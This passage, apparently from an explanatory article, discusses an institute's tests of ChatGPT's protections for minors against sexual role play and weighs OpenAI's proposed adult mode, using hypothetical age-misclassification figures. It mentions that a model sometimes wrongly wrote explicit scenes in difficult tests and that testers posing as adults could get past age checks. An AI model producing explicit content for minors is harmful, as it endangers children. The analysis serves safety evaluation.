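The institute finished its testing nine days before OpenAI published the October card, so ChatGPT's perfect record of refusing sexual role play may not apply to the newer models. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model applies age-appropriate limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that claim covers all subjects together. Outside tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October.

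### What the results imply for an adult setting

The under-18 scores apply only to users whom ChatGPT treats as minors. A 15-year-old with an adult account gets the adult rules, so OpenAI can improve these scores without helping the teenagers its age check misses.

Suppose adult mode existed, anyone classed as an adult could turn it on, and 100 teenagers each asked ChatGPT once for an explicit scene. If the age check had misclassified 12 of them as adults, those 12 would get the scene. The other 88 would be using the teenage version, where GPT-5.6 Luna would wrongly write the scene for one or two of them if it failed as often as it did in OpenAI's difficult tests. The true number should be far lower, because most requests are easier to recognise than those in the tests and ChatGPT has further safeguards. Even if it were one or two, the age check would still cause more of the errors.

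As long as OpenAI blocks graphic erotica for everyone, a mistake by the age check has limited consequences. A teenager misclassified as an adult may get a flirtatious chatbot, which is a real concern, but should not get explicit sex. Adult mode would remove the block on graphic erotica for that teenager too.

The institute wants OpenAI to treat every user who has not verified their age as a minor. If OpenAI did this across ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of adults would have to provide a selfie or a document, or use the teenage version even for tax questions and spreadsheets. Applying the rule only to erotica would inconvenience other users much less. The accounts that claimed to be 19 would then have stayed locked out of erotica unless the testers also got past Persona's check.

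OpenAI could also make adult mode respond to what users write. If someone said they were 13, ChatGPT could suspend explicit content and ask for a new age check, without moving the whole account into the teenage version. This would delay a novelist writing in a child's voice by a few minutes. ChatGPT already recognised the testers' stated age and repeated it to them.
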